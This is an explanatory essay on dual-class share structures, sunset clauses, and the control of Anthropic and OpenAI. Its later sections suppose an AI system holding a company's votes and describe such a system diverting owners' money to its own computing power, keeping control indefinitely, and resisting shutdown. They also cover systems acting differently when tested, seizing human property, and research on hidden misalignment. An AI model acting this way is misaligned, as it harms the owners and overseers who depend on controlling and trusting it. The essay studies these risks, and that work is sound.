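Without such a limit, few founders give up their extra votes. Suppose unifying Northbank's shares would raise the company's value by $1 million but deprive Hanna of private benefits that she values at $150,000. If she owned 30 percent of the shares, her stake would gain $300,000 and she would agree. If she owned 10 percent, it would gain only $100,000 and she would refuse, unless the other shareholders compensated her.

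In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) accept that a founder's control may be valuable when a company first lists. But they argue that her special skills matter less as the business matures, while her shrinking stake makes her control more costly and gives her less reason to give it up. They propose that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected with the controller vote to extend them.

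### Do the benefits fade with age?

In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2022), Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste tested this argument on 695 American companies that went public with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019. They matched 563 of these with single-class companies of similar size and profitability that had listed in the same industry at about the same time. At the end of the listing year, Tobin's q averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a difference of 14 percent. The premium then faded, and after about seven to nine years the dual-class companies were worth less than the single-class ones.

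The average wedge grew from 14.7 to 22.7 percentage points over the first eight years. Companies whose wedge had widened since listing lost about 0.5 more in Tobin's q than comparable single-class companies, while those whose wedge had not widened showed no clear extra loss. This fits the theory, although insiders may also sell their shares because they expect the company to decline.

Only 124 of the 695 companies unified their shares within nine years. They most often did so four to six years after listing and less often after that, as one would expect if founders grew less willing to give up their votes as their stakes shrank.

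Kim and Michaely compared companies before and after their twelfth year on the stock market. Young dual-class companies were worth 9 percent more than similar single-class ones. As they matured, the dual-class companies lost about 10 percent more of their value than the single-class ones did, which left the two groups roughly level. When mature dual-class companies announced that they would unify their shares, their share prices rose by 4.4 percent relative to the market over about a week. Young companies' share prices showed no clear reaction to the same announcement.

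Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) updated this work in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*. In 61 unifications, the share price reaction was 5.2 percentage points higher at mature companies than at young ones. Among 116 single-class companies that announced a plan to create extra votes, young companies' shares rose 2.9 percent on average, while mature companies' shares fell slightly.

The longer-term results are less favourable to unification. Four to seven years after unifying their shares, companies had a Tobin's q 0.67 lower than companies that had kept two classes, adjusting for other differences. By contrast, Cremers and colleagues found that q rose by 0.14 on average in the year of unification, but they did not compare this change with a control group. The long-term figure combines companies of all ages, and half of the unifications in the 2018 sample took place within about five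 years of listing, when extra votes may still have been useful.

### Did the share structure cause the difference?

Endogeneity is a problem here too. If a founder can insist on extra votes because her company is popular with investors, its value will fall when they lose interest, even if the votes do no harm. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain their results, but they found little sign that dual-class companies had better prospects when they listed. Over the three years after listing, sales grew by 41.9 percent a year at dual-class companies and 39.9 percent at the matched ones. But investors may have been paying for growth they expected much later.

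The timing of unification raises a similar problem, because Hanna might give up her extra votes just before retiring, and the new manager might then change Northbank's value. Kim and colleagues found that a founder or family member left top management around the time of only 15 percent of unifications, and excluding these cases did not change the main result. Before the companies changed their share structures, their values had also moved in line with those of companies that kept theirs. An existing trend is therefore less likely to explain the results, but a founder could still have acted on private knowledge of the company's prospects.

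### Could a sunset come too soon?

An expiry date is somewhat arbitrary. On average, the benefits of dual-class shares seem to fade after seven to twelve years, but some founders will deserve to keep control for longer and others for less time. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon have opposed expiry dates based on a company's age. Kim and Michaely, who supported time limits, noted that a founder might take more for herself as the date approached. They suggested letting outside investors vote every seven years or so on whether to keep the two share classes, which would let a good founder stay, though she could not count on winning.

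That uncertainty underlies a more serious objection. Kim and colleagues argue that a founder may work hard on something useful only to her company because she expects to benefit from control later. Without protection, shareholders could remove her once the work was done.

Suppose Hanna owns 20 percent of Northbank and could develop a new ferry network that would make the company worth $4 million more. The work would cost her $1 million in effort and lost opportunities. If the other shareholders could replace her as soon as she finished, she would gain only $800,000 on her shares, so she would not start. If her votes protected her from being replaced and she expected $300,000 in private benefits, she would get that plus a fifth of the remaining $3.7 million, or $1.04 million. She would build the network, and the outside investors would gain $2.96 million. A sunset that halved her private benefits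 would reduce her total to $920,000, so she would not build it.

To test this idea, Kim and colleagues used citations of a company's later patents as an indirect measure of the founder's effort. Citations rose after companies created extra votes and fell after they unified their shares. The 2018 study found that the number of patents fell 27 percent more at dual-class companies than at others as they matured. The newer study added patents missing from the earlier data, which had undercounted those of dual-class companies in particular. This may partly explain why the two studies point in opposite directions.

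They also found that unification had no clear effect on the value of companies with sunset clauses, while companies without such clauses lost value after unifying. They think the sunsets had already weakened the founders' incentives, so unification did less further damage. But investors may also have expected the change and already allowed for it in the share price, particularly where the charter gave a date.

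The theory assumes that pay cannot fully reward the founder's effort. But Northbank could promise Hanna more shares for completing the network, which would also increase her α. Still, the argument has changed some researchers' views. Kim and Michaely recommended time limits or regular votes by outside investors in 2018, but in 2026 they and Levit concluded that the case for sunsets was not clear-cut.

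### What do current rules allow?

In 2018, Hong Kong and Singapore began to allow companies that have shares with extra votes to list, and the London Stock Exchange's premier tier did so in 2021. According to the OECD, these markets and the United States allow such shares when a company goes public but restrict companies from introducing them later or make it difficult.

The European Union's 2024 directive sets common rules for companies joining multilateral trading facilities, markets that often serve smaller companies. It applies only to companies whose shares do not already trade on such a facility or on a regulated market. Member countries have until December 2026 to implement it and can choose their own safeguards for shareholders without extra votes.

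Belgium, France, Italy and Spain also allow loyalty shares, which normally carry two votes once a shareholder has held them for at least two years. The extra vote disappears when the shareholder sells. Doubling the votes on Hanna's 30 percent stake would give her at most 46 percent of the total, so she would lack a majority from the start. Spanish loyalty schemes also expire after five years unless the company renews them.

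American exchanges do not require a sunset. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked them to require one within seven years of listing. A committee of the House of Representatives considered a bill with the same limit in 2021.

### Can a controller remove the limits?

A sunset protects investors only if the founder cannot cancel it. Hanna has enough votes to change Northbank's charter for at least eight years, so she could try to remove a seven-year sunset before it took effect.

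Delaware's 2025 law makes this easier to defend in court. Approval by a committee of independent directors can now protect a controller's decision from legal challenge without a vote by outside investors, except when she buys out the other shareholders. Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that the committee needs only two directors, and that a controller can choose people likely to agree with her. The law has wide reach because companies incorporated in Delaware account for 92 percent of the market value of controlled American companies.

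Bebchuk and Kastiel reviewed all the charters with sunset clauses and found that they commonly did not require outside investors to approve removing the clause. They warn that controllers will now be able to cancel these clauses, or issue non-voting shares and sell them without losing control. They expect more controllers with small stakes as a result.

Investors appear to share some of this concern. After lawmakers announced the bill, Delaware companies' shares fell about 1.4 percent relative to those of similar companies elsewhere, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, and the losses were larger where shareholders were more powerful. But investors were reacting to the whole bill, so the decline does not show how many controllers will cancel a sunset.

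A company going public can write into its charter that removing the sunset or authorising new non-voting shares requires a separate vote of the outside investors. If a company has already listed without such a clause, its outside investors need the controller's consent to add one.

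## Who holds the votes in AI companies, and could an AI system hold them?

People hold the votes in the leading AI companies, although some of them have little or no claim on the profits. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026 with a share structure that gives its founders a majority in most shareholder votes, although they own only about a tenth of the shares. An AI system cannot own shares or sit on the board of a Delaware corporation like Anthropic. But people can let software decide how they vote, and some lawyers think software could run a whole company.

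### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of most votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of most votes | None |
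| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

A limited liability company (LLC) holds the Class F share. The owners of an LLC, called members, set most of its rules by private agreement. The Class F share carries a fixed percentage of the votes, like the Ford family's shares, so Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' share of the votes. The prospectus warns that Class A holders generally cannot change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

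The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects four of the seven directors, and holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Its power comes from electing directors who supervise the managers.

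An empty seat can upset this balance. In early October the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, so the board had equal numbers of directors chosen by the trust and by others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter then in force allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break a tie.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). They sold for $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) calls the $81.3 billion raised a record, but it uses the $75 billion that SpaceX first raised for comparison,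 not SpaceX's final total of $85.7 billion.

### Deadlock and expiry

Any four of the seven founders can decide how the LLC votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the Class A holders decide, because the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a proposal. If 60 percent of the Class A votes go against it, 60 percent of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal fails.

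Founders lose their place in the LLC if they leave Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three founders remained, two of them could direct 50.1 percent of the votes. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Ya Libnan, 2026) describes an earlier draft that also counted founders' successors toward the three, which could have made the share last much longer.

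This sunset clause depends on people rather than a date, so it might not take effect for decades. Even then, the public would not control the board, because the trust's Class T share has no expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would also start serving staggered three-year terms, with about a third facing election each year.

### How much do the founders own?

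The Class F share has no claim on profits, but the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion together. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18.1 billion shares in total. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million Class N shares in a company fund were about 5 percent of Anthropic, which implies about 17 billion before the offering. The two estimates agree fairly well, since the offering involved almost a billion shares.

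The table uses 18.1 billion. The last row assumes that each founder keeps only 2 percent of their current shares, because Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98 percent and still have a say over the Class F vote.

| | Founders' shares | Founders' combined α | Loss they would accept for $1 of private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the offering | 1.68 billion | 9.3% | $9.80 |
| After giving away 80% | 336 million | 1.9% | $53 |
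| After giving away 98% | 34 million | 0.2% | $540 |

The founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to charitable causes, so they expect to reach the middle row. At the offering price, each founder would still have about $4 billion in Anthropic shares, but together they would bear less than 2 percent of any loss.

The figures leave out any options the founders hold. They put each founder's stake at about 1.3 percent, while *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Amodei owned about 2 percent. The gift may also weaken the founders' incentives less than the table suggests, because a founder who cares how much money a charity receives still has a reason to protect the value of the shares the charity owns.

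### Votes without a claim on profits

The holder of a share with no economic rights can still have a stake in the company. The founders vote the Class F share, but they also own billions of dollars of Class A stock, so they lose money if Anthropic's value falls. Their position is similar to Hanna's at Northbank, except that her votes and her claim on profits come from the same shares.

The trustees are meant to have no financial stake. With an α of zero, the factor (1 − α)/α has no finite value, so even a small private benefit could outweigh any loss to the shareholders. But the trustees also gain nothing if Anthropic makes more money by releasing a dangerous product. The trust was designed for that situation and relies on the trustees' judgment and sense of duty rather than their financial interests.

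Because the trustees own no shares, their independence matters more. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the founders helped select the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

### Does the structure protect the mission or the founders?

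Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and pursuing it can cost money. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. The case for the founders' votes is that investors with a majority of the votes could press the company to reverse such decisions.

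The argument resembles Chemmanur and Jiao's case for protecting projects that look like failures at first. But their founder protects a project that eventually makes shareholders richer, while Anthropic's prospectus says its decisions may conflict even with investors' long-term financial interests. In June, Gioino (2026) reported in *Harvard Law* an argument that Wall Street could veto the company's safety mission. The Class F share largely removes that danger in ordinary shareholder votes. It also divides power among seven people, whereas one person controls SpaceX.

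Investors object that they cannot remove the founders for poor management unrelated to safety. If Anthropic delays a model and loses $5 billion in sales, an outside shareholder bears the same loss whether the founders prevented a disaster, misjudged the risk or were protecting their own reputations, and can't easily tell which happened. Anthropic is also using an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchanges normally require independent directors on that committee.

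Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public-benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, so demand exceeded supply at $83, but buyers, who knew the terms, might have paid even more for shares with equal votes.

Some critics worry more about the mission than the share price. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a sound governance body but not one specialised in AI safety. The founders' votes would also protect them from shareholders who wanted more caution. Whether the structure serves its stated purpose therefore depends on what the founders want and whether the directors the trust chooses are willing to oppose them.

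### OpenAI's foundation

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Since October 2025 OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation in which the foundation owns 26 percent. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

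An owner with an α of 26 percent would sacrifice up to $2.85 of company value for each dollar of private benefit, much less than Anthropic's founders would. But the foundation's directors do not personally receive its share of the profits. They may still want the foundation to have more money to give away, and many of them also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, which should make it easier for him to object.

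In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had legal control of the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the decision last. After a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The investors could not outvote the board, but the company needed their money and the work of its employees.

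### Can an AI system be a director or a shareholder?

Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, so Anthropic's trust could not give one of its board seats to Claude. Directors can take advice from software, but they have a duty to inform themselves and use their own judgment. Shareholders could sue directors for neglecting that duty if they approved whatever a program recommended without considering it.

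Companies, trusts and LLCs can own shares, but software has no legal personality, so it cannot own anything. It also cannot vote on a shareholder's behalf as a proxy, because Delaware law lets a shareholder appoint only another "person". Software can still determine how a human or an organisation votes. For example, the members of an LLC could agree that the LLC will always vote its shares as a particular program recommends, though they could normally change that agreement later.

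*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), by the law professor Shawn Bayern, describes a way to leave an LLC with no members. Suppose Hanna sets up an LLC with herself as the only member. She signs an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do whatever a certain program decides, gives the LLC her Northbank shares, and then resigns. The LLC is still a legal person that owns the shares and can vote them, but it has no member who can overrule the program.

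Many state laws dissolve an LLC after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. Two LLCs could also be each other's only member, so that each always has one. This resembles the loop of companies that hid Mary's ownership, except that here no person owns either LLC.

Lynn LoPucki went further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), arguing that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries. He thought this was dangerous and expected criminals to be among the first to do so. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones had no human in charge. If one state banned the practice, such a company could move to another, and states that earn fees from registering companies have little reason to turn it away.

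Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would be unlikely to accept Bayern's reading. Legislators wrote the rules for LLCs without members to deal with events such as the death of a sole owner, and did not intend to let a company exist without people forever. A judge could interpret the law according to that purpose or dissolve the LLC. In practice, anyone who can alter the program or switch off its computers also has power over the LLC, whatever its agreement says.

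In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. The law may not stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in that scheme is the LLC, not the software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address the problem more directly by barring AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers.

### Who decides how funds vote?

Investment funds vote on thousands of company proposals each year, and many have long relied on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. Some funds follow the recommendations automatically. Paul Rose, a law professor, found more than a hundred institutions that did so almost without exception in 2020.

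In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset-management arm would stop using proxy advisers for its American votes and replace them with an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ. The tool analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and recommends votes to portfolio managers. Its role is advisory if a manager considers each recommendation before deciding, but a fund that submits the recommended votes automatically has delegated the decision to the software, even though the fund's name is on the ballot.

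In both cases the fund keeps legal control. American rules require investment advisers who vote for clients to have procedures for voting in the clients' best interest, and using software does not remove that obligation. A fund can also override its software or stop using it. But legal control may matter little if nobody checks the votes. If several large funds used the same model, one error could affect a large block of votes at many companies.

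### AI systems on boards

Most AI systems that companies have described as board members only give advice. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board, but legally VITAL was at most an observer. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC made its AI system, Aiden Insight, a non-voting board observer.

In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI would be an independent board member with a vote. The fund had trained SKAI on its internal documents and past board decisions. The legal effect of SKAI's vote is unclear, because Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies allows only individuals to be directors. The human directors could adopt SKAI's view as their own, in which case its vote would serve as influential advice, or they could agree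 to count its vote when they are divided.

Even a legally valid vote would not give SKAI control, because it would be one vote among several and the Kazakh state, which owns the fund, could remove SKAI.

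## Would humans who own while AI systems vote face the same weaknesses?

Humans who kept the profits of companies while AI systems held the votes would have the same weaknesses as other outside investors, and several of those weaknesses would be worse. Most human controllers own at least a few percent of the company they run, whereas an AI system might own nothing. But no company has yet worked this way, so this is an extrapolation from the record of pyramids and dual-class shares.

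Suppose a change in the law lets an AI system called Helm hold all of Northbank's votes, while Hanna and the public keep all rights to the company's dividends and sale value. Helm chooses the directors, and nobody can outvote it or buy its votes. Helm's position resembles that of the founders behind Anthropic's Class F share, except that they also own ordinary shares and Helm owns none.

### A controller with no stake

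A controller will accept a loss of up to (1 − α)/α times the extra private benefit. The table applies this to a benefit of $30,000, the value Hanna put on having a ship with her family name.

| Controller | α | Largest loss accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna | 20% | $120,000 |
| Helm, with a small stake | 1% | $2.97 million |
| Helm, with no stake | 0 | No limit |

With no stake in Northbank, Helm would give up any amount of the shareholders' money for one more dollar of private benefit, as long as Northbank survived to provide further benefits. If neither of two projects offered Helm a private benefit, it would have no reason to choose the one that was better for shareholders.

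An AI system would probably care little about its standing in a harbour town, so its private benefits would differ from Hanna's. The most likely one is computing power. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine humans paying AI systems in computing power, which the systems would use to pursue their own goals. A system that ran a company could have the company buy computing power for it. Growth could be another private benefit if training had rewarded the system for expanding businesses. Keeping control could be a third, because a system that loses its position can no longer pursue whatever goals it has.

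An AI system with no goals beyond the owners' interests would gain no private benefits from control, so its lack of an ownership stake would do them no harm. The owners' safety would then depend on the system's goals.

### Aims in place of ownership

The formula shows how much the aims have to do. Suppose Helm treats a dollar for Northbank's owners as worth w dollars of benefit to itself. It then compares projects by

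w(V − B) + B,

which is Hanna's calculation with w in place of α. If Helm cares a tenth as much about the owners' money as about its own projects, it behaves like a controller with a 10 percent stake and sacrifices up to $9 of value for each dollar of private benefit. If it cares equally about both, it behaves like a sole owner.

Investors can look up α in a share register but have no such record of w. A stake also affects every decision in the same way, while an AI system's aims may depend on the situation. Helm might give the owners' money full weight in 99 decisions and none in the hundredth, which could be the sale of the company.

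Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment in its models, meaning goals or behaviour that the developers do not want, is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. The report bases this conclusion on experience with earlier models, how the current ones were trained and tests of their behaviour. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment confined to certain situations may be harder to find than the company expects.

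METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

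A system needs considerable ability to run a company, so Northbank's owners could not take reassurance from limited ability. Both documents also concern catastrophes, and a test for dangerous behaviour could easily miss that a system that would never cause one might still buy too many ferries. For now, owners cannot check an AI system's aims well enough to rely on them as they rely on a controller's stake.

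### What would happen to the owners' money?

Self-dealing would change in two ways. Hanna gains by moving profit from Northbank, where she owns 20 percent, to a cannery where she owns 80 percent. Helm owns nothing in either company, so it has no financial reason to do this. But if another company overcharged Northbank $30,000 a year for computing services and spent the extra on Helm's own research, Helm would lose nothing, whereas Hanna lost $6,000 as a shareholder when she overcharged Northbank for her pier.

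The same system might also run both companies, leaving neither side of the contract with a reason to bargain. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, expect AI to lower the cost of detecting fraud and monitoring contracts, which could make such deals easier to catch. That would help the owners only if the monitoring system did not share Helm's aims. Self-dealing would therefore probably increase among companies run by similar systems, but it might decrease where independent systems checked the accounts.

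Helm would clearly have a stronger incentive than Hanna to keep profits in the company. Hanna receives a fifth of any dividend, which gives her some reason to pay one. Helm receives none, so it would prefer almost any other use for the cash. Suppose Northbank has $1 million a year to distribute, but Helm pays out $250,000 and spends the rest on its own projects. If investors expect this to continue indefinitely, the shares are worth a quarter of what they would otherwise be, by the same calculation that explained the discounts on Swedish investment companies.

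If Helm never paid a dividend or sold the company, the owners would receive nothing from the company, despite being entitled to 100 percent of any payout. They could still sell their shares to one another, but a buyer would be paying for a dividend that only Helm could order.

Issuing new shares could take away even that claim. Suppose Northbank is worth $8 million and has 1,000 shares. Helm issues another 1,000 to a company it runs, at $1,000 each. Northbank is now worth $9 million, but the original owners' half is worth only $4.5 million, so they have lost $3.5 million. If humans own the second company, they gain what the original owners lose. Humans as a group lose the money only if AI systems can own property or if the second company has no human owners.

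Whether dilution gets worse therefore depends on property law. But a system that acquired shares would also acquire a stake in the company. With half of Northbank's shares, Helm would sacrifice only $1 of value for each dollar of private benefit. The remaining owners would have a more careful controller, but they would have lost half their company.

Human owners' share of the economy could also shrink even if no company issued new stock. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that human owners would fail to capture some of the value created in each round of growth, and that AI systems would reinvest what the owners missed. If humans kept 99 percent of their share in each round, they would have half their original share after 69 rounds. In the essay's view, incumbents have historically kept less than half per round, which would leave humans with under 1 percent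 of their original share after seven.

The arithmetic describes shares of the total, not living standards. If the economy grew by 30 percent in each round and humans kept 99 percent of their share, their wealth would still grow by almost 29 percent per round. The result also assumes that humans lose part of their share in every round. They would stop losing it if they owned all the new companies as well as the old ones, though the essay expresses doubt that anyone can invest in a whole economy while it is changing so fast.

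A family builds a pyramid partly to control more companies with a smaller stake, but Helm's stake is already zero, so a chain of subsidiaries would not serve that purpose. The layers could still keep money from the owners. If Northbank's profits passed through three holding companies, and each paid out half of what it received, the owners would receive $12,500 of every $100,000 and Helm would control the other $87,500. A long chain would also make it harder for the owners to trace the money.

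The biggest change would be how long control lasts. Human founders grow old, want money to spend and eventually die, and many sunset clauses depend on one of these events. An AI system could keep its votes for as long as somebody ran it. Developers replace their models, but a new version might inherit the votes. Goldstein and Salib describe the ability to remove bad rulers as one of democracy's main strengths, because voters only have to notice that things are going badly. They think this ability matters more when rulers could otherwise stay in power much longer. Northbank's owners could notice that things were going badly and be unable to do anything about it.

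### Which restraints would be left?

A company that needs new money has to treat investors reasonably well. This restraint could be strong at first, since AI is expensive to build. Anthropic could not have sold its shares to the public if buyers had expected to receive none of the profits. But the restraint weakens once a company can pay for its growth from its own earnings, as the families in Almeida and Wolfenzon's theory do when they use the first company's cash. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that many of the fastest-growing businesses will need little outside money.

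Reputation could restrain AI systems better than it restrains families in one respect. If one model ran a thousand companies and cheated investors in one of them, the other 999 would find it harder to sell shares. The Wallenbergs have a similar reason to behave well, but they control far fewer companies. However, a good record is weaker evidence about a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. A new version could also have different aims from the one that earned the reputation. And a system that no longer needed investors would have little reason to protect its reputation with them.

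Courts would have trouble punishing the controller. If a judge fined Northbank $1 million for cheating its shareholders, the shareholders would pay, because they have all the cash-flow rights. A fine on Helm would collect nothing. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, so threats of punishment cannot deter them. Judges could still cancel a contract, order a dividend or take away Helm's votes. Those remedies would work as long as people obeyed the court and somebody could make Helm's computers comply.

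Selling shares early would protect an individual owner, but not owners as a group, since each seller needs a buyer. When investors sell shares in an ordinary company, the price falls, which costs the controller money and may attract a bidder. Helm owns no shares, so a lower price would not cost it money, and a bidder could not buy its votes. Selling would restrain Helm only while it wanted Northbank to issue new shares.

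### Would AI systems respect the shares at all?

These comparisons assume that AI systems would obey the law. Some forecasts go further and assume that human owners would prosper. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the best case as a richer, more unequal Norway with AI in place of oil. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued earlier that people can own and control machines in a way they cannot own and control workers, though he considered the objection that their control would be imperfect.

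*dos capital* lists the assumptions behind such forecasts, including that property claims will hold at any scale and that humans will still invest sensibly when AI systems can outthink them. The comparison with Norway also has a more basic problem if AI systems hold the votes, because they could then influence how much of the revenue humans receive, which an oil field cannot do.

Salib and Goldstein think the danger begins with present law, under which companies own their AI systems. A company can switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own. A capable system would have reason to resist, and the company would have reason to act first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do best by disabling the other, whatever the other did, although both would prefer peace.

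They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. Each trade between humans and AI systems would then benefit both, and a long series of trades could be worth more than a fight. Suppose AI systems could gain $100 million by seizing human property, or $10 million a year by trading with humans. At 5 percent interest, the trade would be worth $200 million, so they should prefer to keep trading. If it brought in only $4 million a year, it would be worth $80 million, and they would gain more by seizing the property.

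This depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value even if AI systems become better at everything, because the systems' time may be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. But the company already has the money behind a shareholder's claim. Their argument therefore applies more strongly to human workers and new investors than to people who only own shares.

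Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, defends a version in which humans do no work. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a conversation with Daniel Filan, he argues that the other 49 American states do not change the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars, because everyone else would fear being next. People who expect to lose their property also stop working and investing. After the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 percent.

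Assadi expects the same fear to protect humans. Suppose there are three kinds of AI system, and the weakest still does useful work. If the other two took human property because humans were useless, the weakest would expect the same treatment once newer systems made it obsolete, so it would oppose the seizure.

Filan objected that AI systems could keep everyone who does useful work and exclude everyone who does not. Assadi replied that an AI system with savings should fear that very rule. Assadi also considered whether upgrades might save AI systems from obsolescence, and asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought AI systems would be easier to improve because engineers can record their training and inspect their workings.

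*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the premise that property would protect humans, arguing that property has always rested on force and that AI systems might recognise one another's claims while ignoring human ones, much as humans ignore the territories that dogs mark. Assadi would answer that excluding humans from property protection threatens every weaker AI system. That answer is convincing if the exclusion applies to anyone who is no longer useful, but weaker if it applies only to humans, since an AI system can then be confident that the exclusion will never apply to it.

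Even if Assadi is right about confiscation, human owners could still lose most of their wealth through low dividends, wasteful investments or a badly priced share issue, all of which can leave their legal title intact. The Samsung merger was lawful, but it probably still moved value from outside investors to the Lee family. A weaker AI system that would resist an open seizure of shares might not see a company that never paid a dividend as a threat to itself. *On Owning Galaxies* similarly warns that AI systems could persuade people to sign away their property in legally binding ways.

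*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* draws the comparison with shareholders most directly. Its fifth argument is that investors already have little power over managers, who know more about the company and care more about it than someone with shares in hundreds of companies. Investors would have even less power if the managers were AI systems that thought faster and coordinated better. *On Owning Galaxies* makes the comparison more briefly, asking whether a chief executive who commanded a superhuman AI would really step down because the board had the legal right to dismiss him.

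Both describe the problem that Berle and Means saw in companies with dispersed ownership, where shareholders have votes but find them hard to use. Northbank's owners would be worse off, because they would have no votes. The formula for α and the lessons about dividends, layers and sunset clauses come from research on human controllers, so applying them to AI systems is more speculative than the essay's point about managers.

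Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, worry about a slower change that could happen even if humans kept their votes. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers and citizens. As AI systems take over those roles, this dependence disappears, and formal controls such as voting may weaken too.

A controller's need for workers can also matter inside a company, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when employees revolted over Sam Altman's dismissal. If AI systems did all the work, no staff revolt could stop a controller, whether human or AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) fears that human elites who no longer depend on workers would have little reason to support public education or a basic income.

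Goldstein and Salib think such warnings underrate institutions. They point out that Marx also predicted that owners of capital would grow ever more powerful, but democracies responded with welfare states and broke up monopolies such as Standard Oil. This example is encouraging for Northbank's owners only if they keep their political votes, since workers used theirs to win those reforms. Goldstein and Salib also warn that AI voters could break a democracy because they are easy to copy. Votes attached to shares do not have this weakness, because a thousand copies of Helm would still have only Helm's shares to vote.

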